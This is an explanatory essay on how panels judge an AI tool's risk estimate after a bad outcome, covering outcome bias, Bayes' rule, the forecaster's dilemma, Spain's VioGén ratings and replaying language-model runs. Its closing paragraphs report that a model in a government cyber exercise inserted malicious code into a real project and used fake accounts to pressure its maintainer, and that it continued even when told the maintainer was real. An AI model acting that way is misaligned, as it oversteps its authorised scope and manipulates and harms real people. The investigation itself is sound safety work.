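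Bernstein suggests that people tend to see AI as magic, and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. This explanation fits the cases where the AI flagged the bleed. It is less convincing where the AI missed the bleed, because the radiologist and the AI agreed. If jurors had thought the AI almost infallible, its agreement should already have been a strong defence, and learning about its errors should have weakened that defence. Perhaps the false omission rate helped the radiologist for a different reason, by showing jurors how rarely a scan marked clear contains a bleed.

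If that is right, it is encouraging for the hospital. When a tool is calibrated, 3% of the patients sent home with a 3% score will deteriorate, so the score is in effect the false omission rate for those patients. Showing a panel the 3%, rather than only "low risk", therefore gives it the kind of figure that made jurors more lenient. But Bernstein's jurors were judging a radiologist, and they might have been less forgiving of the AI.

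The same group studied the brain bleed case again in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of 142 participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% of 140 participants did. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference.

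The experiment does not show whether jurors were impressed by the extra reading or because the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Reading every scan twice also takes time. But in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists who fear that overruling an AI will count against them in court have a reason to go along with it, and their patients then undergo unnecessary tests.

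### Whether following the AI protects the doctor

The doctor at the hospital did what the estimate and the threshold implied, but the evidence conflicts on how much of a defence that is. Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, first asked 59 undergraduates to rate a doctor who had made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computerised decision aid. When the doctor had used the aid, a bad result lowered the ratings less, but a good result also raised them less.

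In a second experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judged only cases that had ended badly. They found less fault with doctors who had agreed with the aid, or had followed it against their own opinion, than with doctors who had used no aid. They blamed doctors who had defied the aid about as much as doctors who had used none. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, though they accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers. Defying an aid may matter more when people decide on a penalty. In another experiment, 249 mock jurors had already found that a physician fell below the standard of care. They were especially punitive towards physicians who had consulted an aid and then defied it.

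Following an algorithm's advice did not protect a judge from blame in Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). The study described a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In two samples totalling more than 2,700 Americans, participants blamed the judge about 9% more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone. They blamed the judge about 6% more than in the judge-alone case if the judge had overruled an algorithm that recommended prison. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a third sample. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge.

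Ozer and colleagues found some evidence that people thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm was neglecting a duty to use their own judgment. That might explain the conflict with the medical results, if people accept doctors relying on instruments but expect judges to think for themselves. A panel could apply either expectation to an emergency doctor who discharged a patient because the screen showed 3%.

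### Human and AI advisers after bad advice

Several experiments on bad advice have found little sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm after seeing the algorithm make errors, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people often did this, and named the tendency, in a 2015 paper. That paper is largely why many researchers expect people to forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's.

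Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people in Britain play the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, they forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, and could revise their own. They lost money for every centimetre of error. Half thought the adviser was an algorithm and half thought it was a human expert, but the advice was identical. The first piece of advice was very poor, and following it cost 30% of a player's starting money. The rest was good. Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

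weight of advice = |final forecast − initial forecast| / |adviser's forecast − initial forecast|

A weight of 0 means that the player ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Between the first and second rounds, the weight changed by about the same amount for both advisers. By the tenth round, players had increased the weight they gave the algorithm by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave the expert. The sample was small, and this difference was only marginally significant in one of the two analyses. The screen showed the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, which may have helped players see the bad forecast as a rare lapse.

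Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares. Every story ended badly because the buyer had either followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. After following wrong advice, people reported similar regret and disappointment whether it came from an AI or an expert, and similar willingness to use the source again (1.86 out of 5 for the AI and 2.04 for the expert). Across all the stories, participants were somewhat more willing to use the expert again, which suggests that people generally prefer human advisers but don't judge an AI's mistakes more harshly. The questions on regret and disappointment were unreliable, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in those feelings.

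When a person and an AI advise together, the person may take most of the blame. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), poor advice mainly reduced trust in the human adviser. People did not trust the AI more after seeing it correct the adviser's errors.

People who use several AI advisers may blame the wrong one for a bad outcome. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command a fleet in a naval game. One AI advised on attack and another on defence, and players saw the final score only after a series of decisions. After a poor score, players often failed to identify which choices had caused it, and tended to blame one of the two AIs. The sample was small, but hospitals may face the same difficulty, because patients can deteriorate hours or days after the advice,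 and by then staff may have used several tools.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to hold an AI's stated probability fixed and vary only whether the harm happened. In Bernstein's study, jurors always read about a harmed patient, and the AI gave a yes or no rather than a probability. Pezzo varied the result by making the diagnosis right or wrong, so the doctors in the two versions had not performed equally well.

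Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures, then tested their memory of the pictures over 40 trials with an imperfect automated aid. After each trial, participants learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. When a participant first chose the right picture but the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if the participant switched and got the answer wrong, and by 3.7 points if they kept their correct answer.

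Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid had made the same mistake both times. But the participants chose whether to switch, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, such as how sure people were of their first answer. The aid also recommended a picture instead of stating a probability. When the aid was right, the final result made no significant difference to trust.

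*Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* (Hidalgo, 2021) draws on experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. One experiment stated the odds and varied the outcome. In it, a politician or an algorithm had to respond to an approaching tsunami. A safe plan would save half the people, while a risky one had a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of failing. When the risky plan failed, participants judged the algorithm's choice more harmful and less morally correct than the politician's identical choice. When it succeeded, they gave the politician more credit than the algorithm. When the safe plan was chosen, they judged the two about equally on harm and morality.

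In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo sums up the wider pattern: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In a statistical model of the answers, the perceived wrongness of a machine's action depended almost entirely on how much harm people saw in it, while for a human's action it depended on both harm and intention. If this carries over to estimates, reviewers may give an AI's estimate of 3% less benefit of the doubt than a doctor's. It may well not carry over, because the algorithm in the tsunami story chose the plan, and the story gave the 50% as a fact, not an estimate. The model also covers very different scenarios, such as an excavator digging up a grave, so its results reflect much more than luck.

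The claim that an injury will make a panel think worse of an AI's 3% estimate is therefore an inference from how people judge human decision makers and forecasters. The inference is reasonable, but the stock experiments give some grounds for doubting how large the effect would be. They varied the outcome while holding a human adviser's forecast fixed, and the outcome mattered a good deal except when the forecast was low. By that standard, an injury might not much lower a panel's opinion of a 3% estimate. However, the surprise in those experiments was a missed profit at odds of 20% or 25%, and a permanent injury at 3% is both rarer and far worse.

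An inexpensive experiment could test for outcome bias directly. Researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same notes and the same 3% risk estimate from an AI, tell one group that the patient recovered and the other that the patient suffered a permanent injury, and ask both whether the estimate was reasonable. They could repeat this with two more groups, who are told that the estimate came from a doctor, to see whether it matters that the adviser was an AI.

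## What one bad outcome can show about an estimate

A panel has some reason to think less of a 3% estimate after an injury, though it may overreact. Patients deteriorate more often when a tool understates their risk, so a deterioration is some evidence that the tool did so. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the panel should change its view.

### One deterioration and nine

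Suppose the panel considers two possibilities for patients like this one. Either their true risk is 3%, as the tool estimated, or it is 9% and the tool understates it threefold. Before the injury, the panel would have put the chance of a threefold understatement at 10%, perhaps because the tool had done well elsewhere but nobody had tested it thoroughly at this hospital. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

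odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed outcome is under one hypothesis than under the other. A deterioration has a probability of 9% if the tool understates the risk and 3% if it doesn't, so the ratio is 3. The probability of an understatement was 10% before the outcome, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. The panel should consider an understatement more than twice as likely as before, but still think the estimate was probably right.

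The answer depends on how probable the panel thought it was, before the outcome, that the estimate was too low. A panel that started at 1% should end at about 3%, and one that started at 50% should end at 75%. The answer also depends on the alternative hypothesis. If a panel member thinks the true risk was 15%, the ratio is 5, and a starting probability of 10% becomes 36%. The highest possible ratio is 1/0.03, or about 33, for the hypothesis that patients like this one were certain to deteriorate. But a reviewer who reaches that hypothesis by searching the notes afterwards should give it a tiny starting probability, because nobody would have proposed it beforehand.

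Patients who stay well are also evidence. The probability that a patient stays well is 91% under one hypothesis and 97% under the other. The ratio is about 0.94, so each such patient lowers the probability of the first hypothesis slightly, from 10% to 9.4% for the first one. It takes about 17 of these patients to offset one deterioration.

A series of cases can be much more informative. Suppose the hospital follows 100 patients with a 3% estimate, and nine deteriorate. The likelihood ratio is then

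(0.09 / 0.03)⁹ × (0.91 / 0.97)⁹¹ ≈ 59,

which raises the probability of an understatement from 10% to about 87%. If only three had deteriorated, it would have fallen to about 0.6%. The balance tips between five and six.

This calculation assumes that the patients' outcomes are independent, which might not hold during a flu outbreak. It also assumes that someone chose the 100 patients before knowing what happened to them. A reviewer who divides a year's 10,000 patients into batches of 100 and looks for a bad one has about a one in four chance of finding at least one batch with nine or more deteriorations, even if the tool is perfectly calibrated.

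A single case can be strong evidence if the stated probability was close to zero. Suppose the tool had put this patient's risk at 0.01% and the alternative was still 9%. The deterioration would then be 900 times as likely under the alternative, and a panel that had given the alternative only a 1% chance of being right should raise that to about 90%. If the tool had given a probability of exactly zero, one deterioration would prove it wrong.

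### Cases that reach a panel because they ended badly

The ratio of 3 applies to a patient chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Panels rarely get their cases that way. If the tool is right, a panel that meets only after harm sees some of the year's 300 or so deteriorations and none of the other 9,700 patients. Every file it reviews has a low estimate and a bad outcome. If the tool were understating the risk threefold, there would be about 900 deteriorations to draw from, but the files would look much the same.

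Among 10,000 patients, at least one is practically certain to deteriorate under either hypothesis. Learning that one did therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so the panel's 10% should not change. The 25% was correct for a patient chosen in advance but is too high for one the panel noticed because of the injury.

The rate at which cases arrive is more useful, since a threefold understatement would produce about 17 deteriorations a week instead of six. If the hospital has only just installed the tool, the panel can also ask how many patients had received a 3% estimate before the first one deteriorated. If it was the first patient, the ratio is 3. If it was the 18th, the ratio is about 1, because the 17 patients who stayed well offset the one who didn't. If it was the 33rd, which is about when the first deterioration would be expected with a sound tool, the ratio is about 0.4,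 and the panel should trust the tool more than it did at the start.

A rough check is to multiply the stated probability by the number of patients who received it. For the 3% estimates, this gives 300 expected deteriorations, so one more or fewer is not evidence that the estimates were wrong. The same check weakens some cases that look like strong evidence against a tool. If a sound tool gives 10,000 patients a risk of 0.01%, the expected number of deteriorations is one. But if it gives 10,000 patients a risk of one in a million, the chance of even one deterioration is only about 1%, and a single case would be a serious warning regardless of how it reached the panel.

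The hospital's admission rule is another source of selection. Unless a doctor breaks the rule, the hospital sends home only patients with estimates below 5%. A list of injuries after discharge would therefore consist almost entirely of patients the tool had rated as low risk, however good the tool was.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found that checking forecasts only after extreme outcomes can make the best possible forecaster look worse than one who exaggerates on purpose. They simulated 10,000 numerical outcomes, with chance accounting for two thirds of the variation and a predictable part accounting for the rest. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome and forecast exactly that. A second forecaster always gave the long-run average, zero. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster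 but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist did about four times as badly as the perfect forecaster over all the outcomes, but did best on the highest 5%. Outcomes usually reach the top 5% because the predictable part was fairly high and chance raised them further, and an honest forecast includes only the predictable part. When the outcome was 2, for example, the perfect forecast averaged about 0.7 and the extremist's averaged about 3.2, which is slightly closer.

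The problem is worst when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made chance a small enough part of the outcome, the perfect forecaster scored best even on extreme outcomes alone. Deterioration is much harder to predict in patients with a 3% risk, because the tool has no information that separates the 3 in 100 who will deteriorate from the rest.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no events. The Brier score, a common way to score probabilities, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For patients who deteriorated, a correct estimate of 3% scores 0.97², or 0.94, while a useless tool that gives everyone a 50% risk scores 0.25 and looks far better. Across all 10,000 patients, the correct tool averages 0.03 and the useless one averages 0.25.

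Counting every patient but giving more weight to the harmed ones does not solve this. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a sound score by a weight that depends on the outcome rewards forecasters for misstating their probabilities. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p, if cases where the event happens count w times as much as the others, the forecast with the best expected score is

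w × p / (w × p + 1 − p).

With p at 3% and w at 10, that comes to about 24%. A developer whose tool was scored this way would get the best score by reporting a 24% risk for patients whose risk is 3%, and the hospital would admit them all. The 5% threshold already allows for the greater harm of a missed deterioration, so including that harm in the estimate would count it twice.

People who judge forecasts in public do much the same when they pay attention only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues mention the Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter in 2012, after an earthquake at L'Aquila killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them three years later. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that forecasters can also gain when a disaster happens. People forget a prediction of financial crisis if the economy does well, but if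 a crisis comes, it brings the forecaster television interviews and book sales.

The remedy in both papers is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened. Tichy explains this with supermarket sales. If an item sold nothing one day, the forecast was too high, because expected sales can't be less than zero. This would be true of even the best possible forecast, so it isn't evidence of bias. Similarly, every patient who deteriorated had an estimate that was "too low", unless the tool had given 100%. A reviewer should instead ask what happened to all the patients given 3%, which is the basis for testing the tool's full track record.

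### VioGén and the 98 homicides

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that she will suffer more. Spain's Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007. An officer interviews the woman, checks other evidence and answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and a statistical formula produces a rating. Until a reform in 2025, the ratings were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. Women with higher ratings get more protection, ranging from follow-up calls to round-the-clock guarding.

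In January 2022, police near Madrid used the VioGén algorithm to assess Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. It rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later he killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a syndicated New York Times investigation, looked for other such cases in reports by a Spanish judicial agency. The reports gave ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

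The 56% counts only women who died, so it means little without knowing what share of all the women assessed got the same ratings. On its own, it doesn't show that VioGén misses more than half of the women in greatest danger. AI Incident Database's *Incident 747*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, reports the 55 of 98 without this comparison. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, misreports the figure as 55 of 247 and concludes that the tool fails in critical situations. If that figure were correct, it would be an impressive result, because only 22% of the women killed would have had low ratings in a system that gives such ratings to the great majority.

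The official figures are in *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial*, a chapter of the annual report by Spain's state observatory on violence against women. The table shows some of the years the homicide reports cover.

| End of year | Open cases | Rated negligible or low | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 95,000 | 88,454 | 93% |
| 2012 | 78,156 | 74,910 | 96% |
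| 2016 | 52,635 | 48,672 | 92% |
| 2020 | 63,656 | 56,905 | 89% |
| 2022 | 75,140 | 63,899 | 85% |

Across the year-ends from 2010 to 2022, the share rated negligible or low was about 92%. If the ratings were unrelated to the risk of homicide, about 90 of the 98 women killed should have had a negligible or low rating, and about 8 a higher one. In fact, 55 had a negligible or low rating and 43 a higher one. On these figures, a woman rated medium or above was about nine times as likely to be killed as a woman rated negligible or low. Using the 2022 share alone, she was more than four times as likely.

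This comparison is rough because it sets the ratings of the women who died against a snapshot of open cases. Police reassess women at extreme risk within 72 hours and those at high risk within a week, so a woman's rating may fall soon after her first assessment. The snapshot therefore probably understates how many women had a high rating at some point. If the 98 ratings came from first assessments, this exaggerates the contrast. But even if a quarter of all first ratings were medium or above, women with those ratings would still have been more than twice as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings.

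Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues in Valencia make the comparison more directly. They report that, from 2013 to 2015, killings occurred in 0.01% of cases rated negligible, 0.02% of those rated low, 0.05% of those rated medium and 0.32% of those rated above that. They also give an older count, in which 64 of 81 women killed between 2007 and 2016 had been rated negligible or low. That share, 79%, is what one would expect from their rates, even though it looks worse than 56%. Applied to the cases open at the end of 2015, the rates put roughly three quarters of the expected killings in the two lowest levels, because nearly all the women had been rated at those levels.

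The rating was also designed to estimate the risk of any new violence, including psychological violence and breaches of a court order, and was never meant to predict homicide. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain*, complain that people have "erroneously interpreted" low ratings before homicides as a failure of the assessment. Several of them helped develop VioGén or work for the ministry, so they have an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic supports them on this point.

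In 2019, the ministry added a separate scale for lethal violence. In tests by López-Ossorio and colleagues, it flagged 84% of the women who had been killed and 40% of those who had not. According to the ministry, about 0.03% of women who report violence are later killed, or about 30 in every 100,000. The scale would flag about 25 of those 30 and about 40,000 of the other women, so about one in 1,600 flagged women would be killed. Martínez Garay and colleagues calculate that if Spain jailed the accused man in each of the roughly 11,000 cases flagged at a given time, it would imprison 846 men for each killing prevented. They think extra police protection for the same women is much easier to justify.

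If patrols and shelters save some of the women with high ratings, women with low ratings make up a larger share of the dead. A figure like 56% could therefore rise because the system was working. The same problem arises at the hospital, where some patients with estimates above 5% stay well only because the hospital admitted and treated them.

Killings are more common at higher ratings, which is reassuring but doesn't show that VioGén works well. A better test is to follow all the women who received a given rating. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk have reported further harm. López-Ossorio and colleagues give about 54% for the two highest levels. These figures rise with the rating, as they should, though they depend on women reporting new attacks. Many people would not call a 14% chance of further violence "low", and a woman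 deciding whether to go home might want to know the number.

### What VioGén's critics have right

Much of the criticism of VioGén does not depend on the 98 homicides. One complaint is that outsiders cannot check the system. The ministry refused to give the New York Times the ratings of all 247 women killed after an assessment. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that it offered to examine the system confidentially and for free. The ministry never took up the offer, so Eticas relied on interviews and published material. Eticas also found that the system's developers had carried out most of the studies of it.

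*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a report by a University of Valencia team, urges caution about blaming VioGén for failing to predict homicides, because such rare events are very hard to predict. But it also finds that outsiders cannot reliably evaluate the system because of the lack of public data. The ministry could settle much of the argument by publishing how many women received each rating and what happened to them afterwards.

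The developers' study of the lethal violence scale shows why outside checks matter. Only about 28% of the 159 women killed in its sample had reported the man. For the rest, trained staff filled in the questionnaire after the killing, using information from teams that review such deaths. The women in the comparison group came from ordinary police reports. Staff who knew that a man had later killed may well have seen more signs of jealousy or control in his past, so hindsight bias could have made the scale look more accurate than it is.

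Critics also doubt the answers to the questionnaire. Martínez Garay notes that 80% of the 31 women whom Eticas interviewed described problems answering the questions. Some women are still in shock when the police interview them, and others are afraid or ashamed. The Star describes a woman, Luz, who repeatedly got a low rating because she was too frightened to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme. Hemid was tired during her interview and wanted to go home, and her neighbours say the police never questioned them. These faults were in the information available before the harm, so a reviewer can use them without relying on how the case ended.

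Police officers can raise the rating but not lower it, and they leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study, and officials also gave it to the New York Times. Some evidence suggests that officers could often learn something important that the questionnaire missed, which would make such a high acceptance rate a concern. When forensic doctors reassessed 117 cases in 2021 and 2022, they raised the police rating in 34% and lowered it in 20.5%, according to Martínez Garay. But judges mostly request these reassessments in doubtful or serious cases, so the doctors would probably change fewer ratings in an ordinary sample.

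The rating can also influence people who never saw the questionnaire. In 2016, a judge cited a rating of negligible risk when refusing a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a case against the state.

Perhaps the most worrying evidence concerns women born outside Spain. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that these women are overrepresented at the lowest ratings. Yet between 2015 and 2021, the number of women killed by a partner or former partner after reporting violence was about five times as high among foreign-born women as among Spanish-born women, relative to population. The government attributes the low ratings to foreign-born women reporting fewer new attacks after the first. The researchers suspect that these women suffer as many attacks but are less likely to return to the police. If so, a tool developed from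 reported attacks would underestimate their risk, and checking it against reported attacks would not reveal the problem. The population comparison cannot prove that the tool underestimates their risk, because foreign-born women also suffer and report more violence to begin with. Testing this would require comparing foreign-born and Spanish-born women with the same rating.

### When it is rational to count the outcome

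Bayes' rule supports Baron and Hershey's exception for people who can't examine the decision itself. Suppose an injured patient's family know only that the hospital sent him home. If one discharge in ten is careless, and patients deteriorate after 9% of careless discharges but only 3% of careful ones, the family should put the chance that his discharge was careless at 25%. This is the same calculation as the panel's, but selection doesn't weaken it here because the family are asking about their own relative, not a patient picked from thousands because he was injured.

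When there are many cases, results can be better evidence than an expert's opinion. Someone choosing a surgeon can learn more from how several hundred similar patients fared than from colleagues' admiration for the surgeon's technique. Secrecy is another reason to rely on results. If a ministry withholds its ratings, the public has little except the deaths to judge them by.

The argument weakens as the reviewer learns more about the decision. Suppose the panel knows that the doctor saw the 3% estimate, examined the patient, found nothing new and followed the admission policy. The injury is then no further evidence of whether the doctor was careful, because a careful doctor with the same information would also have sent the patient home, with the same risk. The injury is still, at most, slight evidence about whether 3% was the right estimate.

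Reviewers who use the outcome also have to use it consistently. If one injury counts against the tool, every patient who went home with a 3% estimate and stayed well should count slightly in its favour. Reviewers should also count the injury only once. A panel member who becomes suspicious because of the injury, and then reads an ambiguous note as a warning sign because of the same injury, has counted it twice.

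Even if the panel could treat this patient as chosen in advance, the chance that the tool had understated the risk threefold would be 25%. That might well justify checking the tool, since a check is a small burden compared with another injury, but it would not show that the tool was probably at fault. Two deteriorations in two patients chosen in advance would raise that chance from 10% to only 50%. The panel could learn much more from a log showing that the tool had treated a missing blood test as a normal result than from either deterioration.

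## Reconstructing what the AI was told and what it answered

Before judging the 3% estimate, a panel has to establish what information the tool had at the time and whether it would usually have given the same answer. The panel can establish the first from records, but the second requires an experiment, which is possible with software but not with a doctor.

### The information cut-off

The information cut-off is the moment the tool gave its advice, after which nothing learned counts for or against the estimate. The panel can apply it by building a timeline of what the tool and the doctor could use. Suppose the hospital's looks like this:

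| Time | Event | Could the tool use it? | Could the doctor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years earlier | Another hospital treats the patient for the same complaint | Only if someone requested the letter | Only on request |
| 13:40 | A nurse records pulse, temperature and blood pressure | Yes | Yes |
| 14:10 | The tool gives an estimate of 3% | | Yes |
| 14:50 | A normal blood result arrives | No | Yes |
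| 15:20 | The doctor sends the patient home | No | |
| Next morning | The patient deteriorates | No | No |
| Next afternoon | The doctor adds a note that the patient "looked pale" | No | Doubtful |

The cut-off for the estimate is 14:10, so the panel cannot count the deterioration against it or the normal blood result in its favour. The doctor decided at 15:20, so the panel should judge the discharge on what the doctor knew by then, including the blood result.

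Each entry belongs at the time the information became available, which may be later than the time it describes. The note that the patient looked pale describes the afternoon of the discharge, but the doctor wrote it after learning of the deterioration. The patient may really have been pale, or the doctor's memory may have changed.

Learning a later fact can also change how people see earlier evidence, as in Roese and Vohs's example of the tumour on the old X-ray. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes such a lawsuit, in which the plaintiff won more than $800,000 even though the defence blamed hindsight bias. If an AI had read the image, reviewers could have rerun it on the same image without telling it where to look.

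### Information the tool did not have

The panel can fairly criticise the tool for misreading the pulse and temperature, which it had at 14:10, but not for missing a blood clot that had not yet formed.

The letter from the other hospital is harder to classify because it existed but the tool did not have it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly separates information that a system could not reach from information that was unclear or misleading. Some tools can ask the doctor questions, while others only read what is already in the record. If this one could not ask for the letter, any fault lies with whoever designed it or connected it to the hospital's systems.

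The panel should then consider whether asking for the letter would have been worthwhile for every similar patient, since nobody knew at 14:10 which one would deteriorate. If each letter takes ten minutes to obtain, requesting one for each of the 10,000 patients a year with an estimate near 3% would take about 1,700 hours of staff time. That might be worthwhile if the letters often change the estimate, and the hospital could test whether they do on a sample of patients.

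### Replaying the case

A replay runs the same model version on the same inputs, with the same settings, instructions and retrieved documents. If the tool is a fixed formula, like the one behind VioGén's ratings, one run is enough, and it mainly checks that the log is correct.

Suppose instead that the hospital's tool uses a language model, which reads the notes and writes its answer a small piece at a time. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same patient can therefore get 3% on one run and 6% on the next.

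A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always takes the most probable piece, which ought to produce the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

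A busy server handles more requests together than a quiet one, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. The tiny difference this makes may change one word of the answer and everything after it. According to a blog post, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent a large model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can also affect the answer, so a faithful replay should use the same hardware if possible.

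Studies of medical AI systems have found considerable variation in their answers when the same case is run repeatedly. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system that reviewed each patient's medicines ten times. Its results were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran four methods of medical triage ten times on 50 scenarios. The method that searched the web was the least consistent, changing its answer in 13 scenarios. Changes in the search results may have contributed, which is one reason to replay a case with the documents the tool originally retrieved.

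Reviewers should compare the AI's answers as well as the decisions they lead to. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 50 tasks, such as ordering a test or a drug, and ran each task five times. At the more random of two settings, the larger model placed an order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. Yet in 22 of those tasks the benchmark recorded the same failure every time. The researchers warn that these rates do not generalise to other models, but a hospital panel that recorded only "admit" or "send home" could similarly miss an AI's estimates moving between 0.5% and 4%.

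Not every system varies like this. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their setup gave exactly reproducible answers at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines describes how to write the calculations so that server load doesn't affect the output. But *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports variation at temperature zero on a commercial cloud service that had no user setting to prevent it.

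### What 200 runs could show

Suppose the panel replays the hospital case 200 times and the median estimate is 3%. The logged 3% was therefore typical of the tool's estimates for this patient. But in 20 of the runs, or one in ten, the estimate is above 5%, and the hospital would have admitted the patient under its rule.

A tenth of the 200 runs exceeded 5%, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 7% to 15%. Ten runs would have been far too few, because there would have been a 35% chance that none of them exceeded 5%.

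The 20 high runs measure how much the tool's answers vary, not the probability that the patient's true risk was above 5%. A tool that understates everyone's risk threefold could give 3% on all 200 runs, so even identical answers cannot show that the estimate was right. Many patients who stayed well would probably have had some high runs too, but a panel member who knows about the injury may be tempted to treat this patient's high runs as the tool's "real" view.

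The variation is a problem regardless of how this patient fared. If the tool's answers vary as much for similar patients, about one in ten of them will get a bed by chance alone. The hospital could easily reduce this by running the tool five times and using the median, which would cut the chance of a result above 5% from 10% to just under 1%.

Other patterns would point to different problems:

| Pattern in 200 runs | Likely meaning |
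|---|---|
| Every run is close to 3% | The tool reliably gives this answer. If 3% is too low, it is probably too low for similar patients as well. |
| The median is 8%, and only a few runs are as low as 3% | The patient went home because of an unusually low answer. The hospital relied on a single run of an unstable tool. |
| Some runs cluster near 2% and others near 12% | Something in the notes may be ambiguous. Comparing the written answers may reveal it. |
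| Runs range from under 1% to over 20% | The tool has no stable estimate for this patient, so the logged 3% means little. |
| No run is near 3% | The replay probably differs from the original conditions, or the log is wrong. The panel should find out which before judging the estimate. |

The panel should also replay some cases that ended well. The hospital sends patients home when a single estimate is below 5%, so some of them will have had an unusually low run. Replays of those cases will tend to give a higher figure than the one logged. If the panel replays only the injured patients' cases, it may mistake this increase for a fault specific to them.

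### Changing one condition at a time

A replay can also show which information mattered. Suppose the panel adds the other hospital's letter, changes nothing else, and runs the case another 200 times. If the median rises from 3% to 9%, the missing letter made a large difference, but if it stays at 3%, the letter would not have changed the estimate, however important it looks now. The panel should choose which facts to test before seeing any results, and should include reassuring ones, so that it can't keep adding worrying details until the estimate crosses 5%.

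The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, used a similar method after an incident in July 2026. During one of the institute's cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", which suggested that it might have attacked them only because it took them to be part of the exercise.

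*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code. The researchers added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. In this part of the experiment, they added up to 16 facts in random combinations rather than varying one at a time. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run.

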